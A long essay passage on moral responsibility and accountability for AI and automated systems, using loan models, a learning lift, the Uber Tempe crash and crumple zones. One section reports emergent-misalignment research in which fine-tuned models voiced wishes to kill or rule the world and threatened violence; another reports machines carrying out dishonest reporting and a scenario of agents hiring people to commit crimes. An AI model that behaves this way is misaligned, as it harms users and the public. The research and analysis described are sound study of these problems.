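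He concludes that only the people who build, program, run, own or manage the system can be morally responsible for the results. Johnson asks whether learning machines are a counterexample.

### Johnson's argument

What becomes feasible depends on what people do, she says, but Matthias and Sparrow write as if each technical advance led automatically to the next, ending in machines that nobody understands. A robot that learns in ways its makers can't follow will exist only if researchers keep working on it and someone keeps funding them. Vivid predictions of autonomous robots can also attract money and make people comfortable with machines that no one is accountable for.

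Development could also go several ways. Johnson bases this on science and technology studies, which examines how technologies and societies affect each other. Historians in the field have found that a finished design tends to look inevitable only in hindsight. During its development, engineers, funders, regulators, manufacturers and the public had competing aims. Johnson's example is a 2012 US Department of Defense report, which suggested that military robots would develop less towards autonomy and more towards supporting human decisions.

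That report shows that an alternative existed, but not that most developers would choose it. Companies have since spent heavily on language models with billions of weights that no one can interpret. Johnson's argument still holds, because people chose to fund those models, but people can have an alternative in principle and still rarely choose it.

Most importantly, Johnson separates two decisions. A responsibility gap arises only if people accept a machine that no one understands or controls and also accept that no one answers for it. They can accept the first without the second. The bank could install a completely opaque loan model and, on the same day, name a director who must explain every refusal to the ombudsman. This is possible because Johnson uses "accountability" in Bovens's sense, which depends on what people expect of one another. How a machine works may affect which arrangement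 is sensible, but it doesn't determine the arrangement.

Johnson argues that whether there is ever a responsibility gap "depends on human choices not technological complexity". People might accept robots that nobody answers for, but she thinks they have good reason not to, because accountability keeps pressure on developers to make their products safe.

The argument works better for accountability than for blame, because people can decide by agreement who must explain a harm and who must pay for it, but not who deserves blame. Matthias can therefore accept Johnson's point about the two decisions and still conclude that in some cases no one deserves blame, but he can't then claim that technology made those cases unavoidable.

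### Design decisions as evidence

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that "artificial" means made by people, who are therefore responsible for the thing by default. In *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), she extends this to machine learning. Developers make design decisions throughout, including which tests to use to judge whether the system has trained enough. They can easily document all of these decisions, and an inspector can ask for the documents.

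Bryson compares this with a company audit. Auditors look for a trail showing that people followed the proper procedures, without asking how an accountant's brain cells produced an entry in the books. She suggests that the law could treat a failure to take such care as negligence.

The business ethicist Kirsten Martin draws the opposite conclusion from Matthias, who thinks a neural network's opacity helps to excuse its maker. She argues that all decisions produce some mistakes, so someone has to be able to find, judge and correct them. A developer who sells an inscrutable system prevents its users from doing this and, in her view, may thereby accept accountability for the mistakes. If the loan officer can neither see why the model refused the nurse nor change the result, that counts against the people who designed it that way.

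Bryson calls it a tautology that AI is always designed, but this doesn't mean that people choose every value a system learns. The bank designed its nightly refit without choosing the weight of 0.482 that the refit produced.

### A lift with two objectives

Much can depend on a single design decision. Matthias's learning lift left an executive waiting for half an hour. Suppose, for illustration, that such a lift can settle on either of two policies for answering 1,000 calls.

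| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | 999 of 28 seconds, one of 1,800 seconds | 1,000 of 32 seconds |
| Mean wait | 29.8 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Mean squared wait | 4,023 | 1,024 |

If the engineers set the lift to minimise the mean wait, it will settle on policy A. If they set it to minimise the mean *squared* wait, it will settle on policy B, because squaring makes long waits count for far more. The half-hour wait adds 1,800² = 3,240,000 to the total, while a 28-second wait adds only 784. The engineers' choice to minimise the mean wait therefore permits the half-hour wait, though no one chose that wait itself.

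Both objectives involve value judgments. Policy A saves 999 passengers four seconds each, or 3,996 seconds altogether, but delays one passenger by an extra 1,768 seconds. Someone who cares only about the total time people lose should prefer it. An engineer who picks the mean because it is the usual measure has also decided that many tiny savings can outweigh one person's long delay, even if she thinks of the choice as technical.

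Squaring doesn't rule out long waits either. Suppose the 999 short waits stay at 28 seconds and only the long one varies. The first objective then favours policy A until the long wait passes 4,028 seconds (about 67 minutes), and the second until it passes 491 seconds (a little over eight minutes). The engineers have to add a separate limit to rule out such waits.

Real engineers never have just two policies to compare, but they can simulate a month of calls and check the longest wait as well as the average. Johnson's argument therefore holds up well in this case, because anyone at the company could have worked out the outcome from the objective with arithmetic.

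### Can anyone choose when everyone is competing?

De George describes an industry in which firms believe that someone will build whatever can be built, and that whoever builds it first will win. In such an industry, it may seem that nobody chooses the result.

Suppose two lift makers can each test their self-learning lifts for another year or release them now. If both test, each earns €10 million. If both release, each earns €6 million. If only one releases, it earns €15 million and its rival earns €2 million. Each maker earns more by releasing, whatever the other does, so both release half-tested lifts and earn €6 million each, an outcome neither wanted.

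De George discusses the Y2K problem, a real harm with no single author. Early programmers stored years as two digits because computer memory was expensive, and by the 1990s their code was buried in programs millions of lines long. Businesses and government in the United States spent about $34 billion to keep computers from treating 2000 as 1900. De George could not identify anyone who started the convention. He thinks the early programmers had some excuse, since they couldn't foresee cheap memory or know that others would build on their programs for decades.

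De George still holds some people responsible. Bob Bemer of IBM saw the problem in the 1970s and proposed four-digit years, but people ignored him. By the early 1990s, the date was close enough that programmers had a duty to raise the alarm, and managers with the authority to act had a duty to do so. De George suspects that some managers left their successors to pay for the repairs. He finds no excuse for programmers who were still writing two-digit years into new programs in the late 1990s.

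The same reasoning applies to the lift makers. Competition explains why each released its lift early, and may partly excuse that, but each still made the decision. A rule requiring both to test would leave each with €10 million instead of €6 million, so the makers have a reason to ask a regulator for such a rule. Johnson counts regulators among the people whose decisions direct technology.

This reply weakens the claim that *people* are in control. The claim is true of people collectively, including those who write the rules, but many of those affected have no say. The nurse did not help negotiate how loan models would work, and the lift's passengers had no say in its objective. De George complains that society never debated whether it wanted to live with computers as it now does.

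### When there is nothing better to choose

Matthias suggested that a lift maker might have had no safer lift to sell. Similarly, the most capable AI system available may be one that nobody understands. Suppose a hospital can buy a readable model that misses 12 cancers in every 100, or an opaque one that misses five. It may be right to buy the opaque one, and the hospital can defend that decision by pointing out that no better system was available and that this one finds seven more cancers in every 100. But the hospital still has a choice, because it could use the opaque model only as a second reader, or use neither model.

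Opacity is also rarely complete. Bryson points out that people can test a system without looking inside it, by changing its inputs and seeing how the output changes. If the bank resubmits the nurse's application with "permanent contract" in place of "short contracts" and the model approves it, she knows what counted against her. This is much easier with a model that has a dozen inputs than with a chatbot that accepts any text.

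In *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Sarma (2026) makes the stronger claim that no redesign within the present approach will make language models respect norms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to finish training such a model, developers ask people to rank its answers, train a second model to turn the rankings into a single score, and adjust the first model to score highly. Accuracy, politeness and safety all go into one number, so a gain in one can make up for a loss in another. Sarma argues that an agent governed by norms treats some limits as beyond any trade and stops before crossing them. On this view, the defect is inherent in optimisation, so developers can't fix it like a bug.

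The lift has this defect too, since either objective penalises a long wait but doesn't forbid it. But its makers can set the limit outside the part that learns, with a written rule that sends the nearest lift to any call that has waited five minutes, whatever the learned policy would do. Sarma answers that no finite list of rules covers every new situation. This is a small problem for a lift, though a serious one for a general assistant.

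Sarma's proof also assumes that maximising an objective determines everything the model does. But a model whose weights are frozen does not maximise anything when it is used; it computes answers from the weights set during training. On unfamiliar questions, those answers may not be the ones that would score best on that objective. Sarma advises people to manage these systems as instruments and not rely on them as professionals. Even if the proof were sound, people would still have to decide whether to take that advice.

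### Behaviour that no design decision pointed to

Unlike the lift's half-hour wait, which was implicit in its objective, some learned behaviour is not implicit in anything a system's makers chose. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples.) In each example, a user asked for help with a program, and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. None of the examples concerned violence or power. Yet when the researchers asked the fine-tuned model about unrelated subjects, its answers sometimes expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

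How often the model gave misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was about 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had picked because they brought out interesting behaviour, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Betley's team also trained two comparison models, and neither showed the effect. One learned from secure code. The other learned from insecure code that users had requested for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. These results suggested that the deception mattered more than the faulty code. The second result now seems less certain, because *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of open models (models whose weights anyone can download) in which this "educational" version was significantly more misaligned than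 the original model.

Other researchers soon produced the effect in other ways. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found it after reinforcement learning and in models that had never had safety training. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, one fine-tuned on medical data, one on finance data and one on sports data. Of each model's 1,344 answers to prompts outside its subject, 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% respectively were misaligned.

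Schreiber and Goldstein ran a much broader test, on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They wrote 240 sentence openings, had each model complete each one three times, and used another AI model to score the completions from 0 to 10. Because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training a little, they compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code. One opening was about what the speaker would do after being betrayed. The secure copy of DeepSeek-V3.1, a large Chinese model, completed it with "end the friendship", while the insecure copy completed it with "track them down and confront them with a gun".

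GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of the 12 open models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both training runs. Three others showed it in only one run, so the same model and data could lead to different results.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open models and also found enormous variation. Qwen3.8-27B, one of the newest, hardly changed, while the most susceptible models scored near the top of the scale. All eight became less coherent after fine-tuning, so part of what looks like malice may be damage to the model's abilities. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in *An Emergent Mirage* but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. The effect is real, but a developer can't assume it will appear in a given model.

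This is the hardest to answer of the four objections to the claim that people control AI because they design it. Betley's team chose the data, the model and the amount of training, but they did not choose to make the model produce threats. A careful engineer could have worked out the half-hour wait from the lift's objective, whereas the objective here was to reproduce insecure code, and no calculation from it would have predicted output expressing a wish to rule the world.

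The best reply is that people can still find the behaviour and often prevent it. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and found that most learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93.3% of the task by step 8 of 40 and was still no worse than its secure copy. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned. OpenAI's customers can't save such copies of GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein trained it at 0.03 times the default learning rate, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

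Early stopping has limits, though. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned by their measure, and stopping early never prevented this without giving up more than a tenth of the task. This is less surprising than the result with code, because reckless medical advice is close to the harmful behaviour they were measuring.

Repairing a model afterwards may be harder than it first seemed. Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples. Rao and colleagues also saw apparently rapid repair, but the effect largely disappeared once they allowed for differences in answer length.

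Researchers have also begun to find warning signs. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, identified internal features linked to deception and manipulation. Strengthening single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents of the kind used in a model's original training, and found that those most closely connected with these features included recurring stories about villains and domination. People chose to train models on text like this, although nobody could have read all of it.

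These findings change what a developer ought to foresee. Betley's team could hardly have been expected to predict the first result. But if the bank now fine-tunes a customer assistant on old sales scripts that play down the bank's fees, it has good reason to test before release whether the assistant has become deceptive about other things, even though it can't calculate this in advance. If the bank doesn't test for this and the assistant starts lying to customers about their legal rights, the bank can truthfully say that no one designed it to do that, but this will be a poor excuse.

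### When AI systems take the design decisions

People made the design decisions in every case so far, but an AI system can make some of them too. Fan and colleagues let a model work out how to change its own weights, and a company could let an AI agent choose the training data or the objective for another system.

Bryson wrote that automating part of the design process doesn't make the result undesigned. That is correct, though incomplete. If an AI agent chooses the lift's objective, somebody decided to let it choose, and somebody could have checked its choice. But the link between the human decision and the half-hour wait is now weaker. An engineer who chose the mean wait as the objective could have worked out that it would permit such a long wait. A manager who told an agent to "improve the lift software" would first have to find out which objective the agent had picked. For that she needs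 a record of the agent's decisions and the time to read it, and the more work the agent does, the smaller the share of that record she can read.

People can also keep some decisions for themselves, as Fan and colleagues did when they put some layers off limits. The lift company could let an agent tune everything except the objective and the maximum wait. Bryson's reply therefore holds only while a company knows which decisions it has handed over and can take them back.

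### Who has this control

The factual claim holds only for people's decisions about a system. They decide whether to train it, what to reward, what it may do and whether to release it. They control its resulting behavior only to the extent that they have tested for that behavior and can still change it. Designing a system doesn't by itself give anyone control over its behavior, as Betley's team found.

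The developer of a large model has the most control of both kinds. It holds the weights, can save copies during training, and can cancel a release. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's closed model has less, because it may be able to change the data and the learning rate but not inspect the model at each stage. The credit union that rents a sealed model can decide only whether to sign the contract and which decisions to hand to the model. These differences matter when several suppliers have to divide accountability, because people may control a system together even if none of them controls it alone.

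The claim is false for most people these systems affect. The nurse can't change the loan model's objective or order a test of the model by contract type, and the executive on the 34th floor can only choose whether to take the stairs.

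## Dividing accountability among the many parties behind a system

So far the bank built its own loan model, so it is easy to see where the nurse should complain. Suppose it rents one instead. A credit bureau sells records of past borrowers to a developer, which trains a general model of repayment. A software company adapts that model to small personal loans and rents it to the bank. A loan officer handles applications, and the bank's board approved the contract and budget. All six influence whether the nurse gets her €6,000.

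| Party | Design decisions it takes | What it can know | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit bureau (data supplier) | Which facts about borrowers to record | Gaps in its records, but not what buyers do with them | Future records |
| Developer | Objective, type of model, general tests | Average performance across many lenders | The model, for every customer at once |
| Software company (adapts the model) | Extra training data, the score needed for approval | Results on its own test cases | The adaptation and the required score |
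| Bank (deployer) | Which loans the model may refuse alone, when to suspend it | Its applicants, complaints and defaults | Permissions, staffing, whether to renew the contract |
| Loan officer (operator) | Almost none | The file on her desk | One refusal, if the rules let her |
| Board | Budget, acceptable risk, who reports to whom | Mostly what managers tell it | Nearly everything at the bank, slowly |

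Suppose the credit bureau records how many employers a person has had, but not whether a job ended because a fixed-term contract ran out. A nurse who moves between hospitals on short contracts then looks like someone who keeps getting fired. The bureau could add the missing fact, but it never sees loan refusals. The bank sees refusals and complaints but can't retrain the model. The developer could retrain it, but its tests average results over many lenders, which hides the nurse's problem. The loan officer who has to tell her about the refusal can do the least to fix it.

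Even a perfect record of what everyone did may not settle how to divide accountability. Suppose the model at first wrongly turned down 9% of contract workers who would have repaid, and loan officers reviewed every refusal and reversed half of these mistakes. Then the software company raised the score needed for approval, and the bank stopped the reviews to save money. The table shows the share of these borrowers who wrongly go without a loan under each combination of these two decisions.

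| | Officers review refusals | No review |
|---|---|---|
| Old required score | 4.5% | 9% |
| New required score | 7.5% | 15% |

The rate has risen by 10.5 percentage points, from 4.5% to 15%. Undoing only the software company's change would lower it by 6 points, and undoing only the bank's would lower it by 7.5. Those reductions add up to 13.5 points, more than the whole rise. On their own, the two changes would have added only 3 and 4.5 points, respectively. Each party can truthfully say that its decision would have done much less damage without the other's, and an ombudsman can't determine from arithmetic alone how much each party should pay.

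### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers that can leave nobody accountable when ordinary software harms people: many hands, bugs, the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues (2022) rework the list for machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* and argue that learning systems make the barriers harder to overcome.

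The rented loan model is a case of many hands. In ordinary software, Nissenbaum found the problem at four levels. No one at a company makes every decision about a product. Separate teams write separate parts, often with code from outside. The finished program depends on other programs. When a machine injures someone, it may be hard to tell whether the code or the hardware failed. Machine learning adds more stages, which developers repeat until a model passes their tests. Developers also start from general-purpose models trained by other companies. These models are also the work of many hands, and their makers may never have thought about loans. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless regard tracing these harms as a solvable technical problem. That seems right where every party keeps records and has to show them, but otherwise it is optimistic.

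Programmers have traditionally excused bugs as "natural hazards of any substantial system", but which errors count as unavoidable can change. Once good debugging tools exist, a mistake they would have caught is careless. Machine learning, by contrast, has made more errors unavoidable, because even a well-made statistical model gets some cases wrong. Engineers distrust a model with perfect accuracy because it has probably memorised its training data.

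Cooper and colleagues imagine a system for detecting skin cancer that proves 94% accurate in tests. If it examines 10,000 patients and gets 600 wrong, its makers can excuse a missed cancer by saying that the system performed exactly as promised. If it gets 1,000 wrong, they can excuse the extra 400 errors as a bug.

Pointing to the 94% is also a way of blaming the computer. People decided that this error rate was good enough, and they could have arranged a second check for doubtful cases. Nissenbaum compares blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, because the bullet played a part but had no intentions. Randomness is a newer excuse. Developers commonly shuffle the training examples, and a different order can produce a model that behaves differently, as researchers found with a tumour detector. People still decide how many versions to train and which of them to sell, even though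 the shuffle is random.

Ownership without liability means companies claim strong rights over their software while their terms of service disclaim responsibility for what it does. Suppliers cite trade secrets to keep independent auditors out. The makers of robots and partly automated cars may also blame customers for misusing a product whose instructions were unclear or misleading. Cooper and colleagues call this "the human user as scapegoat" and give Tesla's Autopilot as an example. Similarly, the loan software company could forbid the bank to inspect the model and then blame the bank for relying on it too much.

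None of these barriers is inevitable. Many computer scientists blamed unfair discrimination by trained models on skewed training data and developed methods to correct for it, when they could have dismissed it as a bug or as inherent in statistics. As a result, a developer who ignores the problem now looks negligent. This precedent is encouraging, but Cooper and colleagues acknowledge its limit. Researchers mostly tried to produce fairer models, which doesn't give people who were unfairly refused anyone to question.

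They recommend professional standards of care and an audit at each stage of development. For the loan model, someone would check the bureau's records before the developer buys them, and check the required score before the bank starts using it. They also favour strict liability for the parties best placed to prevent harm, so that victims don't bear the cost while the suppliers argue.

### The moral crumple zone

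When many people contribute to a system, no one may be blamed for a failure, or the blame may fall on whoever was closest to it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named the second pattern after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, a human operator who had little control takes the blame for an accident, which protects the reputations of the technology and its designers.

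One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in the tank that mattered, so the operators judged it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but people had also designed the misleading control room, and managers had kept the reactor running even though they had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble.

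In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots raised the aircraft's nose when they should have lowered it. The nose rose so far that the computer treated the sensor readings as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. All 228 people on board died. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors on other aircraft.

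Elish traces some of this unfairness to certification. Under American rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. No certificate covers how well the two work together, so if the autopilot meets its standard, only the pilot can be judged to have failed. Yet decades of research have found that people who mostly watch a machine pay less attention and lose their skills, which leaves them poorly prepared to take over in a sudden emergency.

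Operators sometimes escape this treatment. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses when technicians typed commands quickly, while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. Most of the blame went to the manufacturer. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the software error. Crumple zones are more likely after a sudden, well-publicised accident that somebody seems to have had a chance to prevent.

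Elish chose a few famous accidents to illustrate her idea, and much of her evidence consists of headlines, so she can't show how often this happens. Some of the operators also made serious mistakes. She accepts that automation has made flying much safer, and she doesn't argue for less of it. Her idea is most useful as advice to investigators to find out what an operator could see and do, and who decided that, before blaming the operator.

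### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with Uber's experimental self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash from Uber's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

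The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system first classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and switched between the two several times before classifying her as a bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Whenever the classification changed, the software predicted her path without using her earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was crossing the road. It predicted that unknown objects would stay where they were and that vehicles and bicycles would generally travel along their lanes.

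The system predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it not to brake or alert the driver for the first second of such an emergency, because the company worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the crash, not merely to make the impact less severe. By then it was too late to prevent the crash, so the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently.

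The lost positions mattered because, by a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, the car could have stopped in time if the software had predicted Herzberg's path correctly 2.6 seconds before the impact, when it first classified her as a bicycle. The car was then travelling at about 19.9 metres per second (72 km/h) and was about 50 metres from the point of impact. Uber's limits allowed the system to brake at up to 7 m/s², with braking increasing by at most 5 m/s² every second. Within those limits, the car would have covered 26 metres in the 1.4 seconds needed to reach full braking and another 16 metres before it stopped, so the rule about waiting for a second would never have applied.

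Other design decisions removed protections that might have made up for this. Uber's system switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking. The company had also cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. It could check on its drivers afterwards, but rarely did. According to the NTSB, it failed to recognise how easily people stop paying attention to a machine that usually works.

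Vasquez was watching a television programme on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again one second before it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of measures against inattention as contributing factors, and attributed all of these to an "inadequate safety culture". It also listed Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The board's chairman criticised the company more bluntly, calling the crash the last link in "a long chain of actions and decisions", according to Insurance Journal (2019).

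The legal outcomes for the company and the driver were very different. The local prosecutor's office had once worked with Uber on another matter, so it passed the case to a neighbouring county, as ABC15 reported in *Yavapai County Attorney clears Uber in deadly self-driving car crash in Tempe*. In March 2019, that county's attorney, Sheila Polk, found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that she gave no reasons. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, according to Fortune (2019).

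Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, for which she could have gone to prison. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation, Newsday (2023) reported. The conviction could become a misdemeanour if she completed probation, according to ABC15.

| Forum | What it considered | What followed |
|---|---|---|
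| NTSB | The driver, Uber, the pedestrian and the state | A detailed public explanation and safety recommendations |
| Yavapai County Attorney | Whether Uber had committed a crime | No charge and no published reasons |
| Maricopa County Superior Court | Vasquez's conduct | A guilty plea and probation |

In Bovens's terms, Uber had to explain its conduct to the NTSB, but the NTSB couldn't punish the company. The board doesn't assign blame, and US law bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Polk could have charged Uber but didn't have to publish her reasoning. The settlement addressed the family's claim without any public judgment on anyone's design decisions.

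Elish's idea fits this case only in part. She wrote before the NTSB's final report, when it was less clear whether Vasquez had been looking at her phone or at the screen she used to monitor the system. Vasquez had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, because she could see the road and brake. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Blaming her was therefore not a mistake. But she was the only one convicted of a crime, although Uber had chosen to rely on one bored person as the main safeguard and had rarely checked whether that person was watching.

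Nissenbaum's problem of many hands did not stop the NTSB's investigation, because Uber handed over its data and the investigators had the expertise to follow it. They also answered the excuse about bugs by reasoning that an experimental system is expected to fail, so the danger depends on how the company protects people when it does. Of Nissenbaum's barriers, scapegoating mattered most, though the scapegoat was a human instead of the computer. The Tempe police chief told a reporter within days that Uber was probably not at fault, and said she wouldn't rule out charges against the driver.

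### Setting a goal and looking away

Blame can fall too heavily on the person at the bottom of a chain, and people at the top can avoid blame by giving vague instructions. The psychologist Nils Köbis and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), using 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants to study what happens when people can earn money by having a machine cheat for them.

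In the main task, people saw the result of a die roll and earned more for reporting a higher number. Some reported the result themselves. Others had a machine report it, which they instructed by writing explicit rules, choosing the data it learned from, or setting a general goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. About 95% were honest when they reported the number themselves, compared with roughly three-quarters when they wrote rules and only 12 to 16% when they set a goal.

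Anyone who writes a rule that reports a two as a six has to admit to themselves that it is a lie. Someone who moves a dial towards "profit" gets the same result without having to describe it. The machines also carried out fully dishonest instructions much more often than human assistants did, and adding warnings to their instructions reduced this but usually didn't stop it.

A bank manager could do something similar with the loan model. If he wrote "refuse nurses on short contracts", a colleague or a court could hold the rule against him. If he instead asked for an AI agent that will "increase the profit on small loans", he might get the same refusals and could say he never wanted them. The experiments suggest that a vague goal should not reduce the responsibility of the person who set it, although they involved small sums and anonymous strangers and so don't show how often managers behave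 like this. An ombudsman could reasonably ask the manager which ways of increasing profit he ruled out, and treat silence on that point as a failure of care.

AI agents that can hire people add more parties to the chain. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes a user who gives an agent a lawful goal, which the agent pursues by breaking the law. The agent hires people through an online labour platform to do small jobs that look innocent, such as carrying a package whose contents the courier may not know. The courier has no criminal intent, the user never asked for a crime, and the law doesn't treat software as capable of a guilty mind. The scenario is mostly a warning about what could happen, but a platform called RentAHuman already lets agents post jobs for people.

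### By control, knowledge or benefit

One obvious way to divide responsibility is to give the most to whoever had the most control. Cooper and colleagues use this reasoning when they call for strict liability for those best placed to prevent harm. This approach would also have directed more attention to Uber, which chose the braking rules, the number of drivers and the amount of supervision. The developer of the loan model would bear more responsibility than the credit bureau, and the loan officer would bear very little.

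But a rule based on control rewards parties that give control away. If the bank signs a contract that forbids it to suspend the model, it has less control over refusals and would owe the nurse less, although it chose to sign. The rule also has to distinguish real control from control on paper. Suppose the loan officer can overturn refusals with a button but receives 200 of them in an eight-hour day. Even without a break, she has only 2.4 minutes for each. On paper she controls every decision, so she could be blamed for mistakes she had no time to catch. A fairer rule would count control that a party could reasonably have kept, and discount control that the party's employer made impossible to use.

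Krook puts more weight on knowledge and intention. Under the innocent agent principle, the courier's liability is likely to depend on what he knew about the package. Krook would make users and hired workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and would make it an offence to deliberately bypass an AI system's safety limits. But developers would be strictly liable for harm to the public and for risks to society as a whole, regardless of what they knew.

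Each party should be judged by what it would have known if it had tested its product and listened to complaints with ordinary care. Judging by actual knowledge works reasonably well for one courier or one manager, but badly for organisations that can choose what to find out. A bank that never tests its model on contract workers knows less than one that does, and would be judged less harshly. Knowledge can also be split between organisations. In the example of the credit bureau's missing field, the bureau knows that its records leave out the type of contract, and the bank knows that nurses are complaining, but neither has put the two facts together, and a trade-secret clause may prevent them from doing so.

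Dividing accountability by benefit is a sensible way to decide who can afford to compensate the nurse, but it is of little help in deciding who did something wrong. The argument for it is that people who profit from a risky system should not leave strangers to pay for its mistakes. However, the party that profits least may be the only one able to fix an error. Suppose the bank earns €600 from a typical loan and pays €3 for each score, of which €1 goes to the developer. If shares follow income, the developer bears one six-hundredth of the cost of an error that only it can repair, so it has little reason to repair it. A developer that gives its model away would bear none of the cost.

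### Calculating the shares

In *Audita*, an August preprint, Du and Chen (2026) instead propose calculating each party's responsibility from a reliable record of events in groups of AI agents, robots and human supervisors. The system stores every instruction between them in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed, along with a digital signature and a reference to the messages that prompted the instruction. After an accident, software reruns the events with particular instructions removed to test whether the accident would still have happened.

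The reruns are needed because simpler methods often misidentify the cause of a failure. On one set of recorded failures in systems with several AI agents, the best existing methods identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the exact faulty step only 14.2% of the time. They are also designed to find a single cause, although an accident may have no single cause.

Suppose two agents each order a robot arm to move, and either order alone would have injured a worker. Withdrawing one order would not have prevented the injury, so a test that removes one cause at a time would clear both agents. Du and Chen instead look for the smallest set of changes that would have prevented the injury. Here that set contains two orders, so each agent gets a responsibility of 1/2. With three such orders, each agent would get 1/3. If both orders had been necessary to cause the injury, withdrawing either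 would have prevented it, and each agent would get 1. The numbers are degrees of responsibility rather than shares of a total, so they need not add up to 1.

Their method also separates whether someone breached a duty from whether the breach caused harm. For example, a supervisor may have skipped a required check that would have found nothing. She broke a rule, but her failure didn't cause the accident, and a good inquiry should be able to record both facts. In their own tests, the method made about a third as many attribution errors as a standard approach. They intend the method's results as evidence for courts and managers, who would still have to make the judgment.

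An exact answer from this method requires strong assumptions: that the software can repeat the events precisely, that all influence between the parties passes through the log, and that nobody steals a signature. The method also focuses on the incident itself. An investigator who used it on a crash like the one in Tempe could learn a good deal about the late braking and the driver's failure to intervene. But a manager's decision months earlier to put one driver in the car instead of two would not appear among the messages unless someone had recorded it as a duty.

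### One named owner

A rule can give all responsibility to one party instead of dividing it. As Elish notes, US aviation regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft and give that pilot final authority over it. The rule is clear and prevents disputes about who is in charge. For the nurse, one named responsible party would be much better than six companies and officials who each send her to the next.

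The rule made more sense when pilots moved the controls directly. On a modern airliner, the pilot is still fully responsible, although engineers and software have taken over much of the control. Flight 447 shows how unfair the result can be, and Vasquez's role in Tempe was similar. If a bank names its loan officer as the owner of every refusal, it makes the officer a crumple zone who takes the blame for the system's decisions.

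A named owner needs the power to find out what went wrong and to stop the system. In most cases the owner should therefore be an organisation, represented by somebody senior enough to spend its money. It also helps if the owner has to justify its decisions before anyone gets hurt. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to submit a plan for dealing with crashes and inattentive drivers, and have experts evaluate the plan before issuing a permit. Uber would then have had to defend its choice of a single driver in advance to people who could have refused it a permit.

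The bank is the best party to hold accountable for the loan model. It chose to use the system, it can suspend automatic refusals, and the nurse already knows how to contact it. It should explain the refusal, correct it and compensate her if necessary, without first proving which supplier caused the mistake. Afterwards, it can recover money from the software company or the developer according to what each controlled and ought to have known. The nurse doesn't have to wait for these later arguments, which may be long and imprecise, as the overlapping 6 and 7.5 points suggest.

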